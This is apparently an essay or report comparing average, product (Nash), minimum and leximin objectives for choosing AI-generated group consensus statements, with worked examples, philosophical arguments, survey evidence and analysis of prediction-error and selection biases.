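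### Where the winner changes

Raising α moves the choice from A to B and then from B to C. The table gives each statement's overall score.

| α | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.49 | A |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.49 | B |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.49 | B |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 | C |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | C |

A and B tie when

$$4(0.95)^{1-\alpha}+0.10^{1-\alpha}=2(0.85)^{1-\alpha}+2(0.80)^{1-\alpha}+0.35^{1-\alpha}$$

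which a numerical solver puts at α ≈ 0.48. The same calculation for B and C gives α ≈ 5.64. B therefore wins over a wide range, and the Nash objective sits well inside it. At the upper end of that range, a small gain for someone at 0.35 counts about 150 times as much as one for someone at 0.85. Anyone who finds that excessive should hesitate to use the minimum for a case like this one, since the minimum goes further still.

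A parameter value of 1 can mean the average in one paper and the product in another, so people who borrow code or formulas need to check which parameter they have. Armstrong and Mattei write the family with $p=1-\alpha$, so the average is at $p=1$, the product at $p=0$ and the minimum at minus infinity. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to train on feedback from several parties, labels its utilitarian objective $\alpha=1$, the value that gives the product in Armstrong and Mattei's notation.

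### Where each objective places a compromise

The candidates in the five-person table were given in advance, but the objectives also lead to different compromises when any position is possible. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives the example of a town choosing where along a line to place a facility that each resident wants nearby. Minimizing the total distance puts it at the median resident, while minimizing the longest distance puts it halfway between the two most extreme residents, however the others are spread out.

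The same reasoning applies when a statement has to name a number. Suppose five people want urban speed limits of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 40 mph, and each person's approval is 1 at their preferred limit and falls by 0.05 for every mph away from it.

| Objective | Chosen limit | Approvals, in the order above |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 24 mph | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 0.90, 0.20 |
| Nash | 26 mph | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 0.30 |
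| Egalitarian | 30 mph | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.50 |

If the fifth person wanted 60 mph instead of 40, the median would still be 24 mph, so the utilitarian choice would not change. The egalitarian choice would rise to 40 mph, assuming approval fell more gently and so stayed positive. When the other members are close together, the utilitarian objective favors them over an isolated member, while the egalitarian result is determined by that member and the one at the opposite extreme.

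Moulin's other example concerns people who share a radio and each like exactly one of five stations. Say there are 20 of them, and the stations have 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 fans. Under the utilitarian objective, the most popular station plays all the time. Under the egalitarian objective, each station plays 20% of the time. Under the Nash objective, each station plays in proportion to its number of fans, which gives 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5%. A group that selects one short statement can't divide it this way, but a longer statement has to divide its space among different people's concerns.

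### Expected approvers and the chance of unanimity

When the scores are probabilities, the sum is the expected number of people who will approve, whether or not their approvals are independent. If their approvals are independent, the product is the probability that all five approve. The minimum is an upper limit on the probability that all five approve, because all five can't approve more often than the person least likely to approve does.

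| | Expected approvers | Chance that all approve, if independent | Highest possible chance that all approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3.90** | 8.1% | 10% |
| B | 3.65 | **16.2%** | 35% |
| C | 2.45 | 2.8% | **45%** |

Approvals will rarely be independent. Even if the predictor is right about each person separately, a clumsy sentence may put everyone off at once, and an unexpectedly well-written draft may please everyone. These shared influences make the chance of unanimity higher than the product. In the extreme case, each person approves only when everyone easier to please also approves, and the chance of unanimity equals the minimum.

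In a simple model, the approvals are perfectly aligned in this way with probability $c$ and independent otherwise, so the chance of unanimity is $c$ times the minimum plus $1-c$ times the product. B has a better chance than C until $c$ reaches about 57%, after which C has the better chance. A never has the best chance, because B has both a higher minimum and a higher product. B is therefore still the better choice for a designer who wants unanimity and expects moderate correlation.

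One person's approval can also make another's less likely. A vague promise to "reform speed limits" might please one person only if they think it means higher limits, and another only if they think it means lower ones. If each has a 50% chance of approving but they never approve together, the product is 25% and the true chance of unanimity is zero. This kind of dependence could also reduce the chance of unanimity to zero for A, B and C, because for each statement the five probabilities of not approving add up to more than 1.

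The group may also not need unanimity. If four signatures out of five are enough and approvals are independent, A passes 83% of the time, B 60% and C 17.5%. The product is therefore a poor guide to whether a statement will pass when one person can dissent. But a designer can use the product as a compromise between the average and the minimum instead of as a forecast, and then correlation is irrelevant. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes a measure of this sort for online discussions. It multiplies estimated agreement across groups, so one small united group can keep a comment's score low.

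### Ties under the minimum, and leximin

The minimum depends only on the predicted approval of the worst-off participant. Under statement C, it would stay at 0.45 whether the four people at 0.50 all fell to 0.45 or all rose to 0.95. The egalitarian objective therefore gives all three versions the same score, although the last is far better for four people and no worse for the fifth.

Blair and Larson use a worst-case measure of this kind to evaluate consensus statements. They have a language model write on behalf of each participant and calculate the statement's perplexity, which measures how unlikely its text is under that model. The statement's score depends only on the highest perplexity among participants, so improvements for the others don't change it.

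Leximin fixes this by comparing two statements' approvals from lowest to highest until a pair differs. The version of C with approvals of 0.45, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 beats the original because they tie on the lowest approval, 0.45, and its second-lowest is 0.95 rather than 0.50.

An example in *Cardinal Welfarism* shows how the plain minimum can fail to separate options. Five people in an office choose among six programmes of background music. No programme suits both the first and the fifth person, and each of those two gets a utility of 0 from music they dislike. Every programme therefore has a minimum of 0, so all six tie under the egalitarian objective. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities for two of the programmes are (0, 1, 1, 6, 10) and (0, 1, 3, 6, 6). Leximin ranks the second programme higher because its third value is 3 rather than 1, while the sum ranks the first higher,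 by 18 to 16. Approval data will produce similar ties if the scores are whole-number ratings and every draft has someone who strongly disagrees.

No formula can turn leximin into a single number for each statement when approvals can take any value in a continuous range. This is rarely an obstacle when choosing among a fixed set of drafts, because a designer can compare the drafts directly. In Python, for example, comparing two sorted lists follows the leximin rule, so a designer can select the winner in one line.

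Moulin reports that leximin is the only social welfare ordering that never penalizes narrowing a gap while the total stays the same and whose choices do not change when any one increasing function is applied to everyone's scores. This makes it attractive to a designer who trusts the order of the predicted approvals but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

Leximin gives the worst-off participant as much priority as the minimum does. A statement with one approval of 0.44 and four of 0.95 still loses to C, whose lowest approval is 0.45. Exact ties are uncommon when a predictor returns many decimal places, so leximin will usually make the same choice as the minimum.

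Chen and Hooker try to limit this priority by modifying an earlier rule with a parameter Δ (delta), measured in the same units as utility. Under that rule, anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged and gets priority. The rule is utilitarian at Δ = 0 and egalitarian at large values. Like the minimum, it did not penalize lowering other disadvantaged people to the level of the worst off, so Chen and Hooker replaced the minimum with a lexicographic comparison that counts these people too. When approvals are probabilities, Δ is easier to explain to a group than α. Under B, a Δ of 0.2 would give priority only to the fifth person, since the next lowest approval is 0.45 higher.

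### When the objectives agree

If one statement is the best candidate for every person, it wins on the average, the product and leximin, and at least ties on the minimum. The objectives don't depend on which person has which score, so a statement also does at least as well as a rival on all four if, with each statement's scores sorted from lowest to highest, its score is at least as high as the rival's at every position.

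A weaker condition is also sufficient. If we add up each statement's approvals from lowest to highest and one statement's running total is never behind the other's, no objective from the average to the minimum will rank that statement lower. The running totals are 0.35, 1.15, 1.95, 2.80 and 3.65 for B, and 0.10, 1.05, 2.00, 2.95 and 3.90 for A. B falls behind at the third step, so the objectives can rank the two statements differently.

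One statement can have a higher average and a higher minimum than another but a lower product. For example, approvals of 0.30, 0.30 and 1.00 have a higher average (0.533 against 0.530) and a higher minimum (0.30 against 0.29) than approvals of 0.29, 0.65 and 0.65, but a lower product (0.090 against 0.123). This can't happen in groups of two. A statement has the higher product whenever its running total is higher at every step as approvals are added from lowest to highest, and with two participants those totals are just the minimum and the sum.

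The objectives also tend to agree when the candidates differ mainly in a quality that everyone values, such as clarity. If everyone prefers the clearer of any two drafts, the clearest draft is best for everyone. The objective can affect the choice only if disagreement about substance outweighs these shared preferences.

When approvals differ little within the group, the objective hardly affects a statement's score. For a small spread, the score is approximately

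$$W_\alpha\approx\mu-\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

where μ is the average approval and σ² is its variance across the group. For approvals of 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, the average is 0.80 and the Nash score is 0.79875. Among drafts with a spread like this, the average and the product can pick different winners only if the averages are within about a thousandth of each other.

The objectives can disagree even when people's tastes are statistically alike. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) suggests that when resources are divided among people whose utilities are independent draws from one distribution, maximizing the minimum may reduce total welfare only slightly. This result may not carry over to group statements, because an allocation can give different things to different people, whereas everyone in a group gets the same statement. In the five-person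 table, choosing C instead of A lowers total approval by 37%. When Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, drew outcomes at random for three groups and three proposals, the sum and the product disagreed about 17% of the time.

The study by Bakker and colleagues met some of the conditions under which the objectives lead to the same choice. They fine-tuned their generator on drafts that participants had rated highly for quality, which should raise approval across a group. They did not filter those drafts by agreement, so that the candidates would keep a range of stances. But in about half of the cases in one of their evaluations, the group members who took a side had all taken the same one before they saw any draft, which left less room for the objectives to produce different choices.

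## The case for each objective, and what people choose

In the five-person example, the average selects A, which four people would almost certainly accept and the fifth would probably reject. The product selects B, and the minimum selects C. Philosophers and economists have argued for all three rules, mostly with incomes, medical care or laws in mind. Some of their arguments become stronger, and others weaker, when applied to choosing a statement on behalf of a group.

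### The average and the equal-chance argument

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restated an argument for the average that he had first published in the 1950s. He proposed that a person judging two arrangements morally should choose as if they had an equal chance of becoming any member of the society. A rational person would then maximize expected utility. With $n$ people, the chance of becoming each one is $1/n$, so the expected utility of a statement is the group's average, which is what the utilitarian objective maximizes. Someone about to become a random member of the five-person group would have a 78% chance of agreeing with A, 73% with B and 49% with C, and would pick A if they cared only about agreeing.

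Economists derive the utilities in this argument from a person's choices between gambles, so the utilities already include that person's attitude to risk. Probabilities of agreement count as such utilities if agreeing is worth one fixed amount and not agreeing is worth another. Scores for strength of approval may not, because people might accept a lower average score to avoid the risk of a statement they hate. If they value an approval of $u$ at $\sqrt{u}$, the equal-chance argument supports averaging the square roots, which gives the objective with inequality aversion α = 0.5. If they value it at $\log u$, the argument supports the product.

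Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested whether people treat inequality as a kind of personal risk. They asked 300 UK adults to choose between a guaranteed life situation and a gamble between a better and a worse one. Participants first chose for themselves in a medical setting. They then chose as policymakers between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that helped some people and harmed others. Participants were told that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would be among those helped or harmed.

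If the equal-chance argument described how people judge, participants' choices for themselves and for society should match. Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. The median participant weighted a step down about 2.2 times as heavily as a step up when choosing for themselves, and 4.0 times as heavily when choosing for society. This suggests that many people object to inequality for reasons beyond the risk of being worse off themselves, although the medical and policy settings may account for part of the gap. Harsanyi's argument concerns how people should judge, so the result does not refute it.

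A more direct objection to using the average for a group statement is that a statement four people love and one rejects is not shared. Publishing A as the group's position implies that all five members hold it, which is at least 90% likely to be false however much the other four approve. The average doesn't reflect this kind of division. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sum is the same for both, but the product is higher for the first.

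A group can avoid much of this objection by publishing A as the view of most members and recording the dissent. The case for the average is also stronger when a group issues many statements and different members lose each time. If the same member always loses, they get nothing in return.

### The minimum and acceptance by everyone

Rawls also imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, but he did not let them assume probabilities without evidence. He argued that they would follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome was best.

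Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. Under this rule, someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the flight might crash, however unlikely that was. He argued that people who follow maximin implicitly use probabilities, since they act as if the worst outcome were almost certain. In the five-person group, this would mean choosing as if one were almost certain to be the fifth person.

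Harsanyi's moral examples have the same structure. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthier patient would gain far more. Harsanyi's main complaint was that this priority is absolute, so a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everyone else. Choosing C over B is a milder example of this trade-off.

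Rawls did not defend maximin for choices as small as the doctor's. In a 1974 reply that Harsanyi quotes, he called it "a macro not a micro principle". His worst-off group was also a representative social position, not whoever dislikes a particular text. Harsanyi answered that his examples could easily be enlarged, for example to a country deciding which of several hundred thousand patients should have priority. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before the moral principle changes. That is a difficult question for Rawls, but it does not support using maximin in small groups, so anyone who uses the minimum to choose a statement for five people needs a justification other than Rawls's.

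One possible justification for the minimum is that consensus requires acceptance by everyone. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view from which everyone's utility is added up. Rawls's ideal fits a group statement fairly well, because each member must be able to accept what the statement says on their behalf.

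An argument that Harsanyi found weak is also stronger when applied to group statements. Rawls thought that priority for the worst off followed from Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never only as means. Harsanyi replied that using someone as a means involves using their mind or body, or perhaps their property, and that giving a scarce drug to another patient does none of these. But a group statement uses every member's name to support a position, and the fifth person could reasonably complain about this under A.

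Even so, the consensus argument supports setting a floor on each person's approval better than it supports maximizing the minimum. If everyone must accept the statement, each person's approval has to be high enough for them to accept it. Maximizing the minimum doesn't guarantee this, and it selects C even though nobody has more than a 50% chance of agreeing with it. Once everyone does accept the statement, the need for consensus is no reason to keep raising the lowest score at the others' expense.

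The average and the product don't measure whether an outcome is acceptable either. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which concerns decisions among several parties with conflicting aims, adds a separate penalty to the product for outcomes that some party would find unacceptable.

### The product and the bargaining argument

Nash's 1950 argument for the product starts with two people who can make a deal or walk away. He set four requirements for the deal they should reach. No other available deal may be better for both. If the situation is the same for both people, they must gain equally. Changing the unit or zero point of one person's utility scale must not change the deal. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change the one they choose. The only rule that meets all four is to maximize the product of the two people's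 gains over having no deal.

To prove this, we choose each person's unit so that the available deal with the highest product gives both people a gain of 1. No available deal can then have a total gain above 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into the first one would give a product above 1. The larger set of all deals with a total gain of up to 2 stays the same if the two people swap places, so the first two requirements select a gain of 1 for each. Removing the extra deals cannot change the choice, so the deal with the highest product is also the choice in the original problem.

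The proof also relates the product to the other two objectives. With suitable units, the chosen deal has the highest total and gives everyone an equal gain. *FairFRESH* (2026), a study of food recommendations for households, proves the converse for any number of people. If, under some set of positive weights, an option has the highest weighted total and gives everyone equal weighted utility, it is the Nash solution.

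The same study illustrates the third requirement with two people and two foods. The first person values the foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second values them at 0.2 and 0.5. Maximizing the sum gives the first person the food they value at 0.1, for a total of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the first person's values double, maximizing the sum gives them the food they originally valued at 0.3. Maximizing the product gives them that food in both cases. A participant who inflates all their ratings by the same factor therefore gains nothing under the product.

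Nash's argument fits a group statement because members can usually refuse to sign. But his proof needs mixtures of deals, such as a coin toss between two of them, and a group choosing one of 16 drafts has none. A system that chose among drafts by lottery would have them, and would gain a stability guarantee too. Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 theorem suits a fixed list better because it ranks the options directly. They derived the product from conditions much like those the economist Kenneth Arrow had used to study voting.

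The two theories measure gains from different zeros: no deal for Nash, and one of the worst states for Kaneko and Nakamura. In practice, the designer's choice of zero can make any of the three statements win:

| What counts as zero | Winner on the product |
|---|---|
| A score of −1, which is the same as adding 1 to every score | A |
| No chance of agreeing | B |
| Approval of publishing nothing: 0.34 for the fifth person and 0 for the others | C |

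In the last row, A is worse than no agreement for the fifth person, which rules it out, and B is only 0.01 better. The fifth person has this much influence because they hardly mind if the group fails to agree. That is realistic in a negotiation but doubtful as an account of fairness. Moore and colleagues consider the problem manageable, because most decisions have an identifiable default and assessing it is much like assessing any other option. For a group statement, the approval predictor must therefore be reliable about the default as well as the drafts.

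### What participants chose

Moore and colleagues tested these rules by asking people which of several options was the best compromise. Participants imagined advising a local health department on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were fewer days' wait for an appointment, less travel time, cheaper visits or extra years of life. In the main set of cases, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units.

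Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume, or both. Each condition had 102 participants. All lived in the United States, worked on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and had passed a test on reading such charts, which about 80% of applicants failed. The table shows the 216 responses per condition in cases where the proposal with the highest sum was not the one with the highest product.

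| Display | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| Numbers only | 116 | 37 | 63 |

The product's choice was the most popular by a wide margin in every condition. Its share was largest, at 76%, with the area chart, which was designed to make the sum's choice stand out. The charts therefore can't have created the preference simply by highlighting the product's choice. The numbers-only result is harder to interpret, because when the sum and the product agreed, only 42% of those participants picked the proposal that both rules favoured, against 33% for random guessing. Many of them were probably struggling with the numbers.

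These results are good evidence against the plain sum but weaker evidence for the product in particular. Because benefits are limited to 1, 51 and 101, one proposal can have a higher sum but a lower product than another only if it gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the other gives every group 51. The unequal proposal then has a sum of 203 and a product of 10,201, and the equal one has a sum of 153 and a product of 132,651. The minimum also selects the equal proposal, as would a simple preference for equal shares. So the main cases repeat this comparison, varying which group loses out and what the third proposal offers.

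Moore and colleagues found the same trend when they drew benefits at random between 1 and 101. They also reported that participants strongly preferred the product when it and the minimum gave different answers. But they could not separate the product from a sum with a moderate penalty for gaps between groups, because at some settings of the penalty the two rules always gave the same answers on the main set. They doubt that participants were multiplying in their heads, and leave open how people reach their answers.

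The word "compromise" may also have affected people's choices. They may take it to mean that everyone gets something, and more of them might have chosen the highest total if asked for the best policy. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey in 1987 and by Bruner in 2018, found that participants preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. Together, the experiments suggest that most people want some protection for whoever does worst, but far less than maximizing the minimum gives.

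Applying this result to group statements is an inference, because the participants compared material benefits to groups of strangers, and even the smallest benefit was a slight improvement. Low approval can mean that a person rejects a statement published in their name, which seems worse than receiving a small benefit, so people might be more protective of a dissenter. But people are also used to majorities speaking for groups, and they may worry less about one person's disagreement than about a group left without medical care. The result does not seem to have been directly replicated, either with statements or with the original health proposals.

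### How often the sum and the product disagree

Preferring one rule to another matters in practice only when the two select different options. Moore and colleagues measured how often this happened in their own cases and in three existing datasets.

| Cases | Sum and product disagree |
|---|---|
| Benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101 | 17% |
| Benefits of 1, 51 or 101 | 0.82% (162 of 19,657) |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 15% (1,521 of 98,694) |
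| NLPositionality | 1.0% (3 of 291) |
| Moral Machine | 0.7% (89 of 12,600) |

Value Kaleidoscope lists values, rights and duties that count for or against an action, and here these stood in for groups of people. NLPositionality contains different demographic groups' ratings of how acceptable various behaviours are. Moral Machine records whom people in different countries think a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

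Moore and colleagues describe the percentages as ballpark figures because they vary greatly with the form of the numbers. In Value Kaleidoscope, for example, they used scores between 1 and 2, so the highest score is at most double the lowest, which keeps the product's choices close to the sum's. Predicted approvals that go down to 0.1 or lower could produce more disagreements, and so could choosing among 16 drafts instead of two or three options. None of the datasets contains individuals' approval of statements written for their own group, so designers will have to measure the rate of disagreement on their own drafts.

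### How much priority the public gives to the worst off

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, estimated α directly. They asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale of 0 to 10. With the value of moving from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer fell steadily to 49 for moving from 9 to 10. Fitting the family of objectives to all the answers gave α = 0.48, about halfway between the average and the product.

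By coincidence, A and B tie in the five-person example at almost exactly this value, so small changes in the analysis change which one wins. If the fixed value of 100 counts as an answer, the estimate falls to 0.39 and A wins. Among people who said the questions made complete sense, the estimate rises to 0.61 and B wins. Another 21% said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers showed almost no concern for inequality.

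The gambles in the study by Cooper and colleagues imply a much stronger concern for people who are worse off. Layard and Oparina calculated that if moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, those participants valued moving someone from 8 to 10 at between about 2 and 13, depending on the method. That corresponds to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, compared with 0.48 in their own survey. They note that in studies of income, too, choices between whole societies give higher estimates than direct questions. A group that wants to set α by asking its members should therefore expect the answer to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

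The timing of the question could matter too. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α was 0.14 among people who rated their life satisfaction at 10 and about 0.5 among those who rated it at 7 or below. If members of a group behave similarly, those who like the leading draft will give less priority to the person who dislikes it. Asking them to choose the objective before they see any drafts would reduce this problem.

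## How a single outlier changes the result

In the A/B/C example, the fifth person has the lowest approval score for each of the three statements, so the egalitarian objective depends on that person's scores alone. Whether this is desirable depends on why the scores are low.

### Three reasons for a low score

The person may really disagree, as the second participant in the speed-limit case probably would with a draft endorsing the present limits. Such disagreement often remains even when a statement is well drafted. When Bakker and colleagues tested models on questions that had divided a group beforehand, every member at least somewhat agreed with the best model's statement in only 41% of rounds.

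The predictor may instead have misread the opinion of someone who would happily accept the draft, perhaps because it was ironic, very short, or conceded a lot before its conclusion. Prediction errors can be large. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary of other people's opinions on the same question. Predictions from general-purpose language models never had a correlation above 0.4 with these ratings, and a small model trained for the task reached about 0.48. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.48 leaves errors about 88% as large as the spread of the ratings. Newer models may do better, but part of the error comes from raters being inconsistent. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and discarded about a third of the participants because their two sets of ratings differed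 too much.

A person may also reject every draft, perhaps because they object to the question itself or because none of the drafts includes their view. The latter is a risk because the 2025 study found that language models' summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. Participants can also produce any of these patterns by deliberately misreporting their opinions.

A score of 0.10 produces the same minimum in all three situations, but each calls for a different response. A dissenter gives the group a reason to consider another draft, while a misread participant's score needs correcting. Someone who rejects every draft gains little from any choice among them, so the group needs new drafts or a note recording the dissent. Checking each person's highest score across the drafts will identify anyone who seems to reject them all, but the group cannot tell a dissenter from a misread participant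 by the scores.

### Changing one of the fifth person's scores

The table shows the smallest change to a single one of the fifth person's scores that changes each objective's choice.

| Objective | Original winner | Change needed | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | C | Approval of B rises from 0.35 to just over 0.45 | B |
| Nash | B | Approval of A rises from 0.10 to just over 0.199 | A |
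| Utilitarian | A | Approval of B rises from 0.35 to just over 0.60 | B |

The utilitarian choice is the most stable. Even if the fifth person's approval of A fell to zero, A's total would be 3.80, still above B's 3.65.

The product is as sensitive as the minimum to an error in the low score here, because it changes in proportion to each score, and a small error is a large fraction of a score near zero. If the other four people's approval of A rose from 0.95 to 1, A's product would grow by 23%. Raising the fifth person's approval from 0.10 to 0.123 has the same effect. A score of exactly zero makes the product zero, however much the others approve. The sensitivity falls as approval rises. Adding 0.10 to a person's score doubles the product if the score was 0.10, but raises it by only 12.5% if the score was 0.80.

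### Adding someone who rejects every draft

Suppose a sixth person joins the group, with approvals of 0.05 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.03 for C.

| | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.66** | 0.0041 | **0.05** |
| B | 0.62 | **0.0065** | 0.04 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The average still selects A and the product still selects B, but the minimum switches from C to A. It had selected C because of the fifth person's predicted approval. It now selects the statement that the fifth person likes least, because of differences of 0.01 that the sixth person would probably not notice.

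A short proof shows why the objectives respond so differently. Let the new member have the same approval $c>0$ of every draft, and let a draft $s$ have sum $S(s)$, product $P(s)$ and minimum $m(s)$ among the existing members. After the new member joins, these become

$$S(s)+c,\qquad c\,P(s),\qquad \min\big(m(s),\,c\big)$$

The new member adds the same number to every draft's sum and multiplies every draft's product by the same positive number, so the order of the drafts doesn't change under either objective. The same is true at every finite inequality aversion α. But if $c$ is no higher than any draft's existing minimum, every draft's minimum becomes $c$ and they all tie.

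Leximin breaks a tie by comparing the next-lowest scores, which would let the other members' scores decide. But real predictors rarely produce exact ties. They return $c$ plus a slightly different error for each draft, so the minimum selects the draft with the most favourable error. With 16 drafts and errors drawn from the same distribution, each draft has a one in sixteen chance of winning, whatever the other members think.

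Errors in the new member's scores affect the average only slightly. An error in $c$ changes the product by the same percentage as it changes $c$, so an error of 0.01 changes the product by 25% when $c$ is 0.04. If the sixth person's scores for A and B were 0.05 and 0.02, A would win on the product as well.

The worst-case perplexity measure that Blair and Larson use has the same problem. If one participant's opinion makes every statement seem unlikely, that participant determines all the scores.

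### How errors accumulate in the minimum

The minimum is also sensitive to prediction errors in a group with no outliers. Suppose everyone has the same true approval of a draft, and the predictor adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. The errors tend to cancel in the average, but the minimum is off by the largest downward error, which grows with the size of the group.

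| People | Expected minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ below the truth | 0.67σ | 0.45σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ below the truth | 0.53σ | 0.22σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ below the truth | 0.43σ | 0.10σ |

The expected minimum of $n$ draws is as far below the mean as the expected maximum, given in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, is above it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula for the minimum's standard deviation. The average's standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls by 78% between 5 and 100 people. The minimum's falls by only 36%, so recruiting more participants improves the reliability of the egalitarian objective much less than that of the average.

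If this bias lowers every draft's minimum by the same amount on average, it does not favour any draft, but it matters when a designer compares the minimum with a fixed standard. Suppose everyone's true approval of a draft is 0.70, σ is 0.10, and the designer accepts only drafts whose lowest predicted score is at least 0.50. The designer would accept the draft 89% of the time for a group of 5, but only 10% of the time for a group of 100.

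The bias also penalizes drafts whose approval is hard to predict. If five people each have a true approval of 0.70, the expected minimum of their predicted approvals is 0.64 when σ is 0.05 and 0.53 when σ is 0.15. A draft that proposes something unusual could therefore lose to a familiar one that the group likes no better.

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the predictor overrates a draft for everyone by the same amount, the average and the minimum both rise by that amount, and adding people to the group does not reduce this error.

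### Why the winning draft tends to be a lucky one

Best-of-N selection adds an upward bias, because errors have often raised the score of the highest-scoring draft. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by Smith and Winkler, who named the effect. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 16 options, it averages 1.77, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026).

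The minimum is especially prone to this, because a draft can win only if none of its scores is much too low. A good draft with one score that is much too low can lose to a mediocre draft with none. The chance that nobody's score is more than σ too low is 42% in a group of five and 3% in a group of 20. If five people like 16 drafts equally, the winner's minimum will be about 1.1σ higher than a typical draft's, purely by luck, compared with 0.79σ for the average.

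As a result, the average can be better than the minimum at finding the draft with the highest true minimum. Hu and Tang's model gives the winning draft's expected true advantage over a typical draft as

$$\kappa\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true quality, $e$ is that of the error in their measured quality, and κ is 1.77 for 16 drafts. Suppose the drafts differ in quality but all five people like any given draft equally, with τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.10. Selecting by the average gains about 0.066 in true approval. Selecting by the minimum gains about 0.053, because $e$ is larger. (The second figure is approximate, since the model assumes normal errors and the minimum's are slightly skewed.) Everyone's approval of a given draft is the same here, so these are also the gains in the true minimum. The advantage reverses when real disagreement is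 large compared with the errors, because the average then reliably selects drafts that some people dislike.

This may help explain a surprising result from the 2022 DeepMind study. When Bakker and colleagues compared the objectives using participants' actual ratings, the utilitarian choice had a higher minimum than the egalitarian one. They suggested instead that selecting by the average already tends to raise low approvals.

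Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one of them has an inflated score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes cases in which true quality keeps rising as selection becomes stronger from cases in which it rises and then falls. One remedy is to choose a draft at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, so that a single inflated score has less effect on the result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. Another remedy is to favour outputs that resemble the predictor's training data, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes an existing method of this kind for rejecting responses that are better but slightly unusual.

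### When the predictor is less accurate for some people

Suppose all five members have a true approval of 0.70, but the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for four of them and 0.20 for the fifth. The fifth member will have the lowest score about 40% of the time, compared with 15% for each of the others. The egalitarian objective will therefore depend on the least informative score more often than on any other member's.

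This influence does not benefit the fifth person. A draft is more likely to win if the predictor overestimates that person's approval of it, so the winning draft's predicted approval will usually be most inflated for the person the predictor understands least. Overestimation can also hide a real objection. If the fifth person's true approval of A is 0.10 but the predictor returns 0.90, A wins on all three objectives, and the objection is not visible in the scores.

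Tessler and colleagues argue that fairness requires a predictor to be equally accurate for everyone, and warn that otherwise the result may favour participants who are more articulate or better represented in the training data. As with calibration, checking accuracy separately for different kinds of participants can reveal the problem.

### Repairs that use only the scores

A formula that uses only the scores must make the same choice whether the fifth person's 0.10 is accurate or a mistake, so it cannot both protect a lone dissenter and disregard a lone error. The table below shows the results of several rules for the original group and for the group with the sixth person.

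| Rule | Five people | Six people | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | C | A | The lowest scorer | Stability, and everyone else's approval |
| α = 5 | B | A | Low scorers, at a limited cost to others | Stability when a score is near zero |
| α = 2 | B | B | Low scorers, less strongly | Some protection for a dissenter |
| Average of the worst two | B | C | The two lowest scorers | Half its weight can go to an error |
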